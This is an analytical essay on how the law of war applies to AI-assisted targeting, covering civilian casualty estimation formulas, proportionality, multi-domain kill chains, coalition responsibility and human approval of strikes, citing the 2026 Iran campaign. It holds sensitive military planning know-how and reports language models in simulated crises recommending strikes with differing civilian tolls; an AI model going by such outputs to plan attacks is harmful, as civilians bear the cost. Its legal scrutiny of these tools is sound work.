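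To answer the middle questions, staff first draw a circle around the target that is large enough for almost any non-nuclear American weapon. If the circle contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, they record the risk as low and stop. Otherwise they settle on a type of weapon, then a particular warhead, then a fuze that makes it explode underground or inside the target, and each choice can shrink the circle. If a civilian building is still inside, they estimate the casualties:

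estimated casualties = (floor area affected ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For a building near a guided bomb strike, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies within half the circle's radius, and 0.25 if all of it lies farther out.

Suppose a warehouse full of rockets stands near a four-storey block of flats with 20,000 square feet of floor space, half of which is inside the circle. With invented densities of two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six at night, and a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 5 casualties by day and 15 at night. If the corner of the block is a metre closer and falls within half the radius, the estimates become 20 and 60, so a small mistake on a map can quadruple the result or cut it to a quarter.

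Parts of the method tend to overestimate harm. For example, the published radii are rounded up, and the density tables assume that buildings are as full as they normally get. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to treat the result as "ground truth", and state that the method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's duties under the law of war. CICDE (2014), a publication of the French armed forces' doctrine centre, likewise presents such estimates as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them.

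### What the estimate leaves out

The American method does not count people whose presence staff cannot predict, such as drivers on a nearby road or someone walking past. It also assumes that the weapon works as designed and leaves out secondary explosions, which could be the main danger to the flats if the warehouse is full of rockets. Even a "low" result allows for some harm. In the first three of the method's five levels, the edge of the circle is where an unprotected person standing in the open has just under a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If ten people were standing just outside it, a strike that staff had recorded as low risk could seriously wound almost one of them on average.

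Estimates of civilian harm omit the most when the target is misidentified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that misidentification causes most incidents of civilian harm. If a targeted warehouse is really a bakery, the estimate leaves out the bakers because staff have counted them as part of the target. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* adds that a careful weighing would also miss deaths that occur because nobody saw the civilians or because unidentified material exploded.

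The casualty formula also covers only people whom the explosion itself would hurt. Staff assess toxic plumes and floods separately, but a strike on an electricity substation may kill people days later, after water pumps stop and families drink from a river. States disagree about how much of this indirect harm the law requires a commander to consider. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual includes deaths that would follow soon after an attack cut off a hospital's power, but leaves out more remote harm. The ICRC would include any foreseeable indirect harm. The ICRC's reading fits the treaty's wording better, because the treaty refers to what an attack may be expected to cause and sets no time limit.

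Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters expect AI tools to make operations more accurate and more lawful. The case is strongest for hurried attacks. An aircrew or a forward observer may make a "field" estimate and call it in by voice, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a degraded mode that can increase the risk. Software could run the full calculation in the same time. It could also classify nearby buildings, which takes analysts a long time by hand, and repeat the estimate when a street fills up. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the story NDTV carried, that they hoped for automated checks against public maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

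A model of the power and water networks could trace which clinics depend on a substation. A commander who had such a model could hardly claim that the later deaths were unforeseeable, so better prediction would add to the harm she has to weigh. But if designers only automate the old formula, estimates will come faster and still omit the same passers-by. There appears to be no public comparison of estimated and actual harm with and without these tools, so the claim that they make estimates more accurate is plausible but untested.

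### Can software do the weighing?

The main objection to computing proportionality is that expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to the two. Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose work the Asser Institute summarises, describes the assessment as contextual, qualitative and value-laden. She warns that an algorithm's recommendation may compromise the human decision it is supposed to inform.

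Military advantage is also hard to enter as a number because it depends on the rest of the plan. Suppose an enemy brigade can retreat over either of two bridges. Destroying one may delay the brigade by an hour if the other still stands, but may trap the whole force if the other has already fallen. If the commander then moves her main attack elsewhere, neither bridge may matter much. A value that an engineer entered last month can't reflect these changes. Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified the treaty that they would judge the advantage from an attack as a whole and not from its isolated parts.

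People who favour computation can reply that commanders already compare things with no common unit. A commander who accepts two expected civilian casualties for one kind of target and refuses at twenty has shown roughly where her limit lies. Recording that limit would let others inspect it and stop two officers from treating identical cases differently. This argument is serious because human inconsistency can also kill people. But a limit drawn from past decisions is only as lawful as those decisions, and one set in advance may not fit the next case. Recorded limits would be more useful for flagging unusual decisions for a lawyer to question than for making decisions.

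The choice of software can also act as an unwritten limit on expected civilian harm. In Drinkall's simulated crises, the average expected civilian toll of the strikes was 28.4 for Llama 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. An officer who replaced one model with another in a planning tool could change the harm involved in its recommended plans, probably without thinking of it as a legal decision.

A more modest proposal is for software to estimate the harm, and for a person to judge the military advantage and weigh the two. Software can also rank options by harm. If two plans would destroy the warehouse equally well, but one would injure five people and the other none, choosing between them doesn't require deciding how much harm the advantage justifies. Similarly, when several targets would give a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger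 civilians least.

Ranking plans by expected harm is difficult because "harm" combines deaths, injuries and damage. If one plan would probably injure three people and another would wreck the pump that supplies a village with water, somebody has to decide which is worse before the software can rank them. Listing each kind of harm separately would leave that decision to the commander. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting as a whole more mechanical and objective. That may be welcome for measuring blast, but a calculated finding of "not excessive" would only look objective, because it would depend on values that somebody chose.

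### Choosing the least harmful means

Even an attack that passes the proportionality test can be unlawful. An ICRC report on an expert meeting states that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), these include the choice of weapons and methods. If a small munition would destroy the warehouse without hurting anyone, causing five casualties with a large bomb is unlawful, however valuable the rockets are. Jessica Dorsey argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that commanders must exhaust these precautions before and during the proportionality test. Otherwise staff may spend their effort justifying harm they could have avoided.

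The choice includes the weapon, fuze, aim point, direction of attack and time of day. No option is safest in every case. An artillery shell fuzed to burst in the air does less damage to buildings but scatters fragments over anyone outside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend this kind of fuze where civilians are likely to take cover indoors. If a tool applied that assumption to a school at playtime, when children are outside, it would recommend the more dangerous fuze as the safer one.

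Faster software can make the duty to choose the least harmful means of attack more demanding, as it does the duty to verify targets. A staff with a map and ten minutes might reasonably compare three ways of attacking. If its software can compare 400 in a second, lack of time no longer excuses missing a less harmful one. Military needs also count in deciding what is feasible, so a commander doesn't have to use her last small munition today if she will need it beside a hospital tomorrow. The duty also doesn't clearly require a poor army to buy the software. But an army that has software able to sort options by harm, and uses it to sort them only by speed, will find it hard to argue that a less harmful option was not feasible.

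Suppose the screen shows only the five quickest options, and the one option that would harm nobody ranks fortieth. The commander may have acted reasonably on what she saw, particularly if nobody had told her how the list works. The force may still have broken the law, because Article 57 also binds "those who plan" an attack, who could include the officers who chose what the shortlist would show. The fortieth option was also in the force's own system, so the state could not easily claim it was unavailable. No court has yet ruled on such a case.

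Designers can avoid most of this problem by always displaying the least harmful option that would still achieve the aim, wherever it ranks, along with the time, risk or scarce munitions it would involve. The commander could still reject it, but she would do so knowingly, and the record would include her reason.

### When small errors add up

Suppose a force carries out 500 strikes, and staff estimate before each one that it will harm two civilians, for a total of 1,000. If their method misses half of the harm, the strikes harm 2,000 civilians, which is 1,000 more than anyone agreed to.

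No single approver is likely to notice that the estimate is too low, mainly because nobody sends her the combined results of the strikes. If harm varies randomly around a true average of four, about a quarter of the strikes will harm two people or fewer and appear to confirm the estimate of two. A strike that harms four people doesn't prove the estimate wrong either, since about one strike in seven would harm at least four even if the average really were two. Over ten strikes, though, she would see about 40 people harmed instead of 20, which is hard to put down to chance. In practice she would need more than ten, because whole families live together and the harm comes in clusters.

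When fifty analysts estimate harm separately, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out. If all fifty use one tool, its error affects every strike, but a force can correct one tool more easily than fifty people. A speaker quoted in Defense Daily argued that recalibration could remedy a systematic underestimate in the American method. Recalibration could also correct an overestimate, permitting strikes that staff had wrongly rejected as too harmful. Both corrections require reliable casualty counts, because a tool recalibrated against records that miss half of the dead will underestimate deaths in future strikes.

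Each of the first hundred approvals may have been reasonable on the information available at the time. But once a commander learns that strikes are causing twice the estimated civilian harm, she can no longer reasonably expect two casualties from the next strike just because the estimate is two. She has to weigh four against the expected military advantage, and some attacks that would have met the proportionality test under the old estimates will no longer meet it.

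### Why a cut-off is not the legal test

Many forces have given commanders a cut-off for expected civilian casualties. The American term is "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", and early in the Iraq war the figure was reportedly 30. If the estimate for a strike is above the cut-off, the defence secretary or the president decides, unless they have delegated the authority. With a cut-off of 10, the strike beside the flats would be labelled "Day attack only", because the estimate is 5 by day and 15 at night.

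The cut-off determines who may approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. It takes no account of the particular advantage at stake. Nine expected casualties would be under the limit of ten whether the target were one lorry or the missile battery aimed at a city. The cut-off also doesn't test whether a smaller weapon would do, and it ignores damage to homes and water supplies and any casualties the estimate omits. A standing permission to kill a set number of civilians for each junior fighter, like the one that officers described in Gaza, is therefore no defence if the harm was excessive or avoidable.

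The Pentagon dropped these values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. In the same report, Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, called them "critical" because they force commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. She is right about a cut-off that sends hard cases to someone more senior, but staff may come to treat every case below the cut-off as approved. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a similar drift with AI, in which states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment and civilians are less protected.

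Software that searches for plans below a cut-off also tends to select plans whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose that each available plan would actually harm 12 civilians on average, and that the estimates are wrong by up to four in either direction, at random. If the tool discards every plan with an estimate above ten, it has underestimated the harm of every plan that remains. A staff that compares three plans has about a 40 per cent chance of finding none below the cut-off, and would then have to refer the decision upwards or call off the attack. A tool that compares 300 plans will almost always find one. Before anyone relies on that plan's figure, a second team should estimate the harm by a different method.

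## Kill chains that run through space, cyberspace and the sea

Suppose the launcher now carries anti-ship missiles and stands on a headland beside a small port, protected by a radar-guided air-defence battery. An American-led coalition wants to destroy the launcher, and its software proposes a chain with three links. A commercial satellite would photograph the launcher, a cyber operation would disable the battery's radar for 15 minutes, and a destroyer 200 kilometres offshore would fire a cruise missile. At 880 kilometres an hour, the missile would take about 14 minutes to arrive.

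The software can exchange data with all three links in seconds, but getting permission takes longer because each link has a different owner and is governed partly by its own body of law.

| Link | Who can order it | Law to add to the general targeting rules | What the software would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | The agency or command that holds the contract, if the company and its licensing state allow it | Outer Space Treaty, the company's licence, possibly neutrality | When the satellite took the picture, and any limits on its use |
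| Cyber operation | Cyber Command, under authority delegated from above | Disputed rules on what counts as an attack | How the radar will fail, for how long, and what else will fail with it |
| Missile | A maritime or regional commander, through the ship's captain | Law of naval warfare and neutrality | Borders of neutral waters, and ships near the missile's path and target |

### The satellite and its owner

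A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away in half an hour, so the software has to record when the satellite took the picture, not when staff received it.

American commanders can get such pictures fairly easily. Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) describes how the Space Force and an intelligence agency supply regional commands with unclassified commercial images and analysis. Other armies may find the supply less reliable. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet delayed its images of the Gulf region by 96 hours, then by 14 days, and by early April was withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request. A smaller force that relied on those images would have lost the first link of its kill chain without any enemy action.

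Governments have this influence partly because the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and continuously supervise their companies' activities in space. A neutral government doesn't necessarily breach neutrality by letting one of its companies sell satellite images to one side in a war. A 1907 treaty lets neutral states leave private telegraph cables open to armies at war. Articles of War applies that rule to satellites by analogy, but cautions that the analogy is loose for imagery.

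The opponent may respond by attacking the company, and the law treats its staff and its satellites separately. An analyst who publishes general images or photographs of damage will often keep her protection as a civilian. If she sends the coalition the launcher's position for this strike, she may be taking a direct part in hostilities and could lose that protection. Her office doesn't become a target just because she works there.

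A satellite becomes a military objective if it meets the test in Article 52. In a large network, it is hard to show that disabling one satellite would offer a definite military advantage. The Leiden Law Blog's *Starlink* puts the Starlink communications network at more than 10,000 satellites, so destroying one would hardly weaken it. A company with a few high-resolution cameras in orbit is more exposed because each one is harder to replace.

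Companies may not know that they are exposed to attack. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *Satellites, War, and Humanitarian Law* (2026), ICRC officials describe a "knowledge gap" in which firms rarely know how armed forces use their satellites. Kill-web software could widen this gap, because an order for a picture of the headland may look like any other order. Under the ICRC's guidance, an analyst who has no idea that her work is guiding an attack is not taking a direct part in it. Her ignorance doesn't protect the satellite, because the test for objects depends on what they contribute to military action.

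Many satellites also serve civilians. The ICRC's *Protecting essential civilian services on Earth from disruption by military space operations* notes that essential civilian services rely even on systems that armed forces own, such as satellite navigation. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, is building a separate military network called Starshield, but according to the Leiden Law Blog, Starshield has only about 200 satellites and still depends on Starlink. Until Starshield can work without Starlink, separating the two gives Starlink's civilian users limited protection.

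According to Articles of War, the loss of a satellite service does not itself count as civilian damage in the proportionality test, but planners must count the deaths, injuries and physical damage that the loss would foreseeably cause. Jamming that interrupts television for an hour might therefore add nothing to the estimate, while jamming that cuts off ambulance dispatch could add several deaths.

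Destroying a satellite also creates debris. In 2007 China blew up one of its own weather satellites in a test, leaving more than 2,000 fragments at least ten centimetres across. No state has done this to an enemy satellite in war. The proportionality rule would apply to such an attack, and the Woomera Manual, an expert restatement of the law on military space operations, includes it as Rule 38. ISMLLW (2024), a society for military law, comments that debris and multi-purpose satellites make the calculation much harder. The American method for estimating harm on the ground starts with a circle around the target, but fragments in low orbit go round the Earth about every hour and a half, and some stay up for decades. If a force could have jammed the satellite or disabled its ground station instead, it would struggle to show that destroying the satellite was the least harmful means.

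### When a cyber operation is an attack

The radar is a military objective, so the coalition may try to disable it. It is less clear whether disabling it by computer counts as an "attack". This matters because the proportionality rule and most of the precautions apply only to attacks.

The best-known test for whether a cyber operation is an attack comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations. An operation is an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Under this test, loss of function is enough if the repair requires new physical parts. The manual doesn't bind states, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes its contents as only the opinions of the experts who wrote it.

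States disagree about whether a cyber operation must cause physical harm to count as an attack. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions. Six broadly require physical harm, 12 accept that disabling something can be enough, and six leave the question open. Most states have said nothing. Some positions are hard to classify. New Zealand refers to loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss, but the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand with the states that don't require physical damage.

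If the coalition's malware burns out the radar's power supply, both camps would call it an attack. If the malware freezes the radar's software for 15 minutes and then lets it restart, Denmark's position suggests this is not an attack, because the effects are unlike those of a bomb. France would call it an attack because the radar stops providing its service, even temporarily.

Even if the operation is classified as less than an attack, commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians. Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent on whether the principle of distinction also applies. They first write that such operations may be directed only against military objectives, but later treat distinction as not applying to an operation that merely deletes data. The first position fits the treaty better, because Article 48 covers "operations" as well as attacks.

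In this chain the missile strike is plainly an attack, and the coalition disables the radar only to let the missile through. Israel, which otherwise takes the narrow view, accepts that a loss of function counts as an attack if it is a link in the chain leading to expected physical damage. Its example is a power cut at a military airfield that makes an aircraft crash. Although the missile, not the frozen radar, destroys the launcher, the cyber operation is part of the method of attack, so Article 57 covers the choice to use it. It is sounder to assess the civilian harm from the cyber operation and the strike together, because otherwise a force could divide one attack into parts and leave out the harm from one of them.

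### Shared power, shared networks and data

Suppose the malware can't reach the radar, so the cyber team plans to shut down the substation that powers it. The substation also powers the port's water pumps and a clinic's refrigerators. The planning software may list both methods the same way, as "radar off, 15 minutes", although the second could harm people who have nothing to do with the battery. The outage may also last longer, because restarting a damaged grid can take days.

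Something similar happened in February 2022, when a cyberattack at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disabled modems on the KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut off civilian customers in several countries and stopped a German company from remotely monitoring about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. They were far outside any circle that staff would have drawn around a target in Ukraine. Unlike a blast, which weakens with distance, a network failure can reach anyone who depends on the same equipment. To trace those dependencies, software would need information that often belongs to private companies or to the enemy.

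Another dispute is whether data counts as an object. Suppose the battery's crew keeps its software in a data centre that also holds the district's social-security records, and the coalition considers using a wiper, malware that deletes files. If data is an object, the records are civilian objects and the coalition must count their loss. If it isn't, the loss counts only to the extent that it harms people or physical things. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states that had stated a view. Two, Israel and Denmark, say data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. Seven say it is, or that at least some civilian data deserves the same protection, and two want further study. The ICRC argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would defeat the purpose of the law.

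Treating data as an object also makes military data a possible target. Biggio and Kastelic point out that an attacker might then have to delete military files instead of destroying the building that holds them, if both gave a similar military advantage and deletion endangered civilians less. That would be better for the people in the building, provided the malware deleted only the military files. If it spread through the data centre without distinguishing between files, it would be an indiscriminate attack under this reading. The targeting software therefore needs information about how a cyber tool spreads, which the tool's owners may be unwilling to reveal.

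### The missile and the ships around it

Article 49(3) of Additional Protocol I applies the treaty's targeting rules to every attack from the sea against an objective on land. For parties to the treaty, the destroyer's missile is therefore subject to much the same rules as artillery fired from a field.

The legal rules change if the crew drives the launcher onto a freighter and puts to sea. The detailed targeting rules then no longer apply as treaty law, unless the fighting may affect civilians on land. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea, while the rules for land require everything feasible. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "reasonable" is slightly less demanding. The difference may be small in practice, because many of the treaty's rules also bind states as custom in every domain, according to the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025). Software that records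 only "launcher, hostile" would miss both the change in rules and the freighter's civilian crew.

The freighter may be neutral. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) defines a neutral as any state that is not a party to the conflict. A neutral-flagged ship loses its protection if it fires missiles for the enemy. But if it may only be carrying missile parts, the aim under the traditional law of naval warfare is to capture it rather than destroy it.

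Under that law, a warship may order a merchant ship to stop and search it. If the merchant ship keeps refusing to stop or resists the search, the warship can increase force step by step, starting with warning shots and sinking the ship only as a last resort. If the ship does neither, a 1936 rule that still binds 51 states forbids sinking it until the passengers, crew and ship's papers are in a safe place. Recommendation software doesn't suit this procedure well. A tool that labels a ship "probable contraband, 0.87" and recommends a missile strike skips the order to stop, the search and the warning shots. It should probably recommend sending a boarding party.

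Stephens and Zeith argue for keeping these older limits when a warship enforces a blockade or searches for contraband. A captain who only suspects what is in a ship's hold can't verify a target as Article 57 requires, and a ship doesn't become a military objective just by running a blockade. Their argument is persuasive because the stepwise procedure gives the crew a chance to comply, and a strike based on a score would not. They also want states to say much more clearly how the modern rules apply at sea.

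The software also needs data on where neutral waters are. The coalition may not fire from a neutral state's territorial sea, which usually extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, or send the missile through that state's airspace. Ships' transponders help identify the traffic near the headland, but crews can switch them off or make them broadcast a false identity, and small fishing boats may not carry them.

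### Why authority doesn't move as fast as data

The Air Force's doctrine on *Command and Control* describes command and control as "the act of exercising authorities". An air headquarters connected to a cyber unit can therefore see what the unit can offer, but isn't entitled to give it orders. Colonel Ohlund, who leads the Air Force's battle-management programme, made the same point about MASH, the experiment that linked several planning tools. He told Henley that an air battle manager has no authority to "execute a space or cyber effect", but is expected to prepare the information and "package the options for the general". He wants computers to do that preparation and present the options to "the right commander".

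The chain against the launcher may have no single right commander. A regional commander can order the destroyer to fire, while the cyber operation may need approval from Cyber Command or someone above it. Separate control makes sense because a cyber tool may have taken years to put in place, may stop working once the enemy has seen it, and may pass through computers in a third country. An air battle manager concerned with one launcher is badly placed to judge whether the tool is worth using. But separate control causes delay, during which the launcher may sink a ship.

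A 2018 US presidential memorandum let the Pentagon start cyber operations without first asking the White House, and the Biden administration later began to review it, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Authority can also be withdrawn suddenly. In early 2025 officials said that Defense Secretary Hegseth had paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, according to 23ABC's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*. The Pentagon later denied any stand-down, so it is unclear what stopped. Planning software that didn't receive such an order would keep recommending cyber tools that nobody was allowed to use.

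Software can therefore easily assemble a chain before its parts have the approvals they need. Suppose, with invented times, that the launcher will stay on the headland for 45 minutes and the software has two ways to deal with the radar.

| Way to disable the radar | Time to carry out the strike | Time for the slowest approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | 14 minutes | 180 minutes | 194 minutes |
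| Jamming aircraft | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |

Software that ranks chains by time to strike but ignores approval time will recommend the cyber operation, although the launcher will have left more than two hours before the strike could finish. The jamming aircraft is the only option that works, even though it looks slower. Designers could fix this by counting approval time as they count flight time, and by recording who holds each authority and when it expires.

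Chains with more owners are also more likely to stall. If five approvals each have a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that all five arrive in time is only 59 per cent.

Pressure on the last approver is more dangerous than delay. The image has arrived, the destroyer is ready, and the screen shows one missing permission. The cyber commander may think she is approving a brief radar failure, while the maritime commander may assume somebody else has considered the water pumps. Each could act sensibly on what they see without anyone weighing the whole attack. Approving the three parts separately does not amount to a lawful decision on the strike. One commander needs to see the combined harm from all the links, and the destroyer shouldn't fire until that commander has approved the attack and the software has recorded every other permission.

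### Coalition partners

Now suppose that the destroyer is British, the cyber team American and the image analyst German. Britain and Germany are parties to Additional Protocol I and the United States is not, but even Britain and Germany may read the treaty differently. Biggio and Kastelic put Britain among the states that broadly require a cyber operation to cause physical harm before it counts as an attack, and Germany among those that don't. A British lawyer might therefore treat the 15-minute radar failure as a military operation that falls short of an attack, while a German lawyer might apply the full rules on attacks.

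Partners also disagree about the law of naval warfare. A 2023 commentary in Defense One argued that parts of the San Remo Manual go beyond actual law, and recommended the newer Newport Manual, written by experts from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States. Neither manual is binding. A coalition could use one as a planning guide, but each state would still have to obey its own treaties.

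Britain and Germany have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, but the United States has not. The convention lets its parties fight alongside non-parties, but they may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request them when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs. A British officer who asks a shared system to destroy the launcher hasn't expressly requested cluster munitions, even if an American rocket battery responds with them. If the screen lists the munition and she selects it, her position is much harder to defend. A marketplace like the one DARPA designed, which hides the supplier's method, would make it hard for her to know which case she is in.

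Governments also impose national caveats, which restrict what their forces may do in a coalition. A government might let its aircraft refuel others but not bomb, or forbid strikes in a certain province. In coalition air campaigns, a national officer known as a "red card holder" can refuse a mission on the government's behalf. Software could store written caveats as rules and remove the kill chains that break them, but many caveats depend on judgement or on politics at home. The software should therefore send doubtful cases to the red card holder and never treat a lack of reply as approval.

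Secrecy makes all this harder. The host commander of the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment told DVIDS that the organisers kept its classification low so that allies could take part. That worked well for an exercise, but cyber tools and military satellites are among the things states guard most closely. In a war, the German analyst might learn only that something will disable the radar at 14:02, which is too little for her government to judge the operation.

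Her government could still be responsible for its part. Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, which the International Court of Justice has treated as customary law, covers a state that helps another break international law. The helper is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the unlawful act and if the act would also have been unlawful for the helper to commit. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend to assist the violation. If Germany supplies a picture for what looks like a lawful strike, and the British ship then ignores a crowded ferry beside the launcher, Germany is probably not responsible. If Germany knew that earlier strikes in the campaign had repeatedly ignored such crowds, continuing to send pictures would be much harder to defend. A shared system that sends damage reports to every partner would make it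 harder to claim ignorance.

Under the second condition, a state is not responsible for helping a partner break a treaty that the helper never joined. A state has less protection if it only interprets a rule differently from its partner. If a court decided that civilian data is an object, a state that had always denied this would still have been bound by that rule.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for them. The ICRC reads this as a duty not to assist violations and to try to prevent them, including violations by partners. The United States disputes that states have a legal duty to prevent violations by others.

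Germany's constitutional court considered a real link of this kind in July 2025. Two Yemeni men wanted the German government to do more to stop the United States from using a satellite relay station at Ramstein air base for drone strikes in Yemen. The court rejected their complaint but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. It did not find such a danger here because there was not enough evidence that the American criteria for telling lawful targets from civilians were legally indefensible. So a state that supplies a link can't ignore how its partner chooses targets, but this court allowed the partner considerable room for legal disagreement.

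## What the person approving a strike still decides

The launcher in the wooded valley is now on the approval screen, where the commander sees a photograph of a vehicle, a label, and two ways of destroying it, each with a button. How much she decides depends on what other people and the software settled earlier, and on whether she is able to disagree. People who defend these systems nonetheless cite her approval as proof that a human decides.

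### Choices made before the screen appears

| Earlier choice | In the launcher example (invented) | What the screen doesn't show her |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Long vehicles near farm tracks | Nobody asked for a search for civilians nearby |
| Which sources to trust | Radar ranks above a villager's phone call | The villager reported a timber lorry |
| How much evidence is enough | Any vehicle scoring above 0.85 | The threshold was 0.95 last week |
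| Which options to show | The two quickest | A slower option would endanger nobody |
| In what order | The large bomb first | The two options scored almost the same |

A human staff makes the same choices and can make them badly, but the commander can ask an officer why he ignored the villager's report, and she may overhear analysts arguing about it. If software set the report aside, she can find out why only if its designers built it to keep a record she can open.

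Some of this filtering took place in the 2026 war with Iran. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, Manson (2026) reports a Central Command spokesman's account that AI helped with the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and harder analysis. This division of labour is sensible, but the screening also determines which data the analysts never get to verify. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), written by a former Navy intelligence officer, the language model Claude helped planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. If so, it influenced decisions in several rows of the table.

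### What a real decision requires

The commander needs enough time for the difficult cases, and the average review time doesn't show whether she has it. If 95 files in 100 take a minute to check and the other five take an hour, the average is about four minutes. A schedule that allows four minutes for every file leaves far too little time for the five that matter most, so she has to be able to suspend the time limit when a file needs longer.

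She also needs information that could change her mind, such as the age of the photograph, the origin of each report and any evidence that the vehicle is a lorry. A confidence score is a poor substitute for these details. To use them competently, she has to know the weapons, the law, the area and the mistakes this software tends to make.

The options of the person approving a strike should include waiting, asking for another look at the target and not striking it. She must also be free to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a form and a difficult call with a general, she will approve some strikes that she doubts. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement may become "increasingly procedural" when a force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting.

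It is hard to tell from the records whether an approver had all this. Refusing two targets out of 1,000 could mean that the files were excellent or that she had stopped reading them.

### The tempo in Iran

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. One person approving every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign had settled into 300 to 500 targets a day. At that pace, one approver would have three to five minutes per target, and ten would have roughly 30 to 50 minutes. Keeping ten approvers on duty around the clock would take about 30 people in eight-hour shifts.

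The number of approvers is not public. It is also unclear whether each target needed a separate approval, since a commander can approve a whole list at once.

The arithmetic also assumes that every target was new, which is its main weakness. Armed forces normally open a large air campaign with targets that staff have studied for months or years. If commanders had approved 900 of the 1,000 beforehand, a single approver would have had 14 minutes for each of the remaining 100. The share they actually approved beforehand is unknown. Manson put the total at just over 2,000 several days into the war, so the pace fell quickly. That would fit with forces striking the prepared targets first, but tired crews or a shortage of munitions could also explain it.

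Advance planning therefore means we can infer much less from the tempo of strikes, at least for the first day. Each target still needs a check on the day, because a file approved in January describes the building as it was in January. Officials have reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, among other things, for the strike on the school in Minab. Even a two-minute check of each target would take about 33 working hours for 1,000 targets, which a large staff could manage if somebody had assigned them the work.

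AI's contribution to the tempo is less certain than the headlines suggest. People familiar with the operations told Manson that Maven was in use and that Claude had become central to it. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, which American forces carried out without any of this software. A high target count is therefore weak evidence of AI's role.

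In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan credits AI with producing target recommendations at unprecedented speed. She also cites a general's claim that AI cut the time it took to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If that is right, the faster intelligence made crews safer but did not hurry the people who approve strikes.

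*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who calls the time for reviewing targets "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result. Feldstein gives no times, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement. O'Connor also cites a report that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. With fewer targets left, an approver has more time for each but may also face more pressure to accept weak ones. In Gaza, an officer described lowering the threshold when targets ran short, but there is no public report of this happening in Iran.

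### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The best-known wartime examples involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the battery received no friendly identification signal. British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the Patriot crew had waited. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy Hornet, killing the pilot.

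The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board, later criticised the Patriot system's largely automatic way of operating, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Unwarranted distrust of machine advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, can also kill people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the airliner that the ship shot down in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

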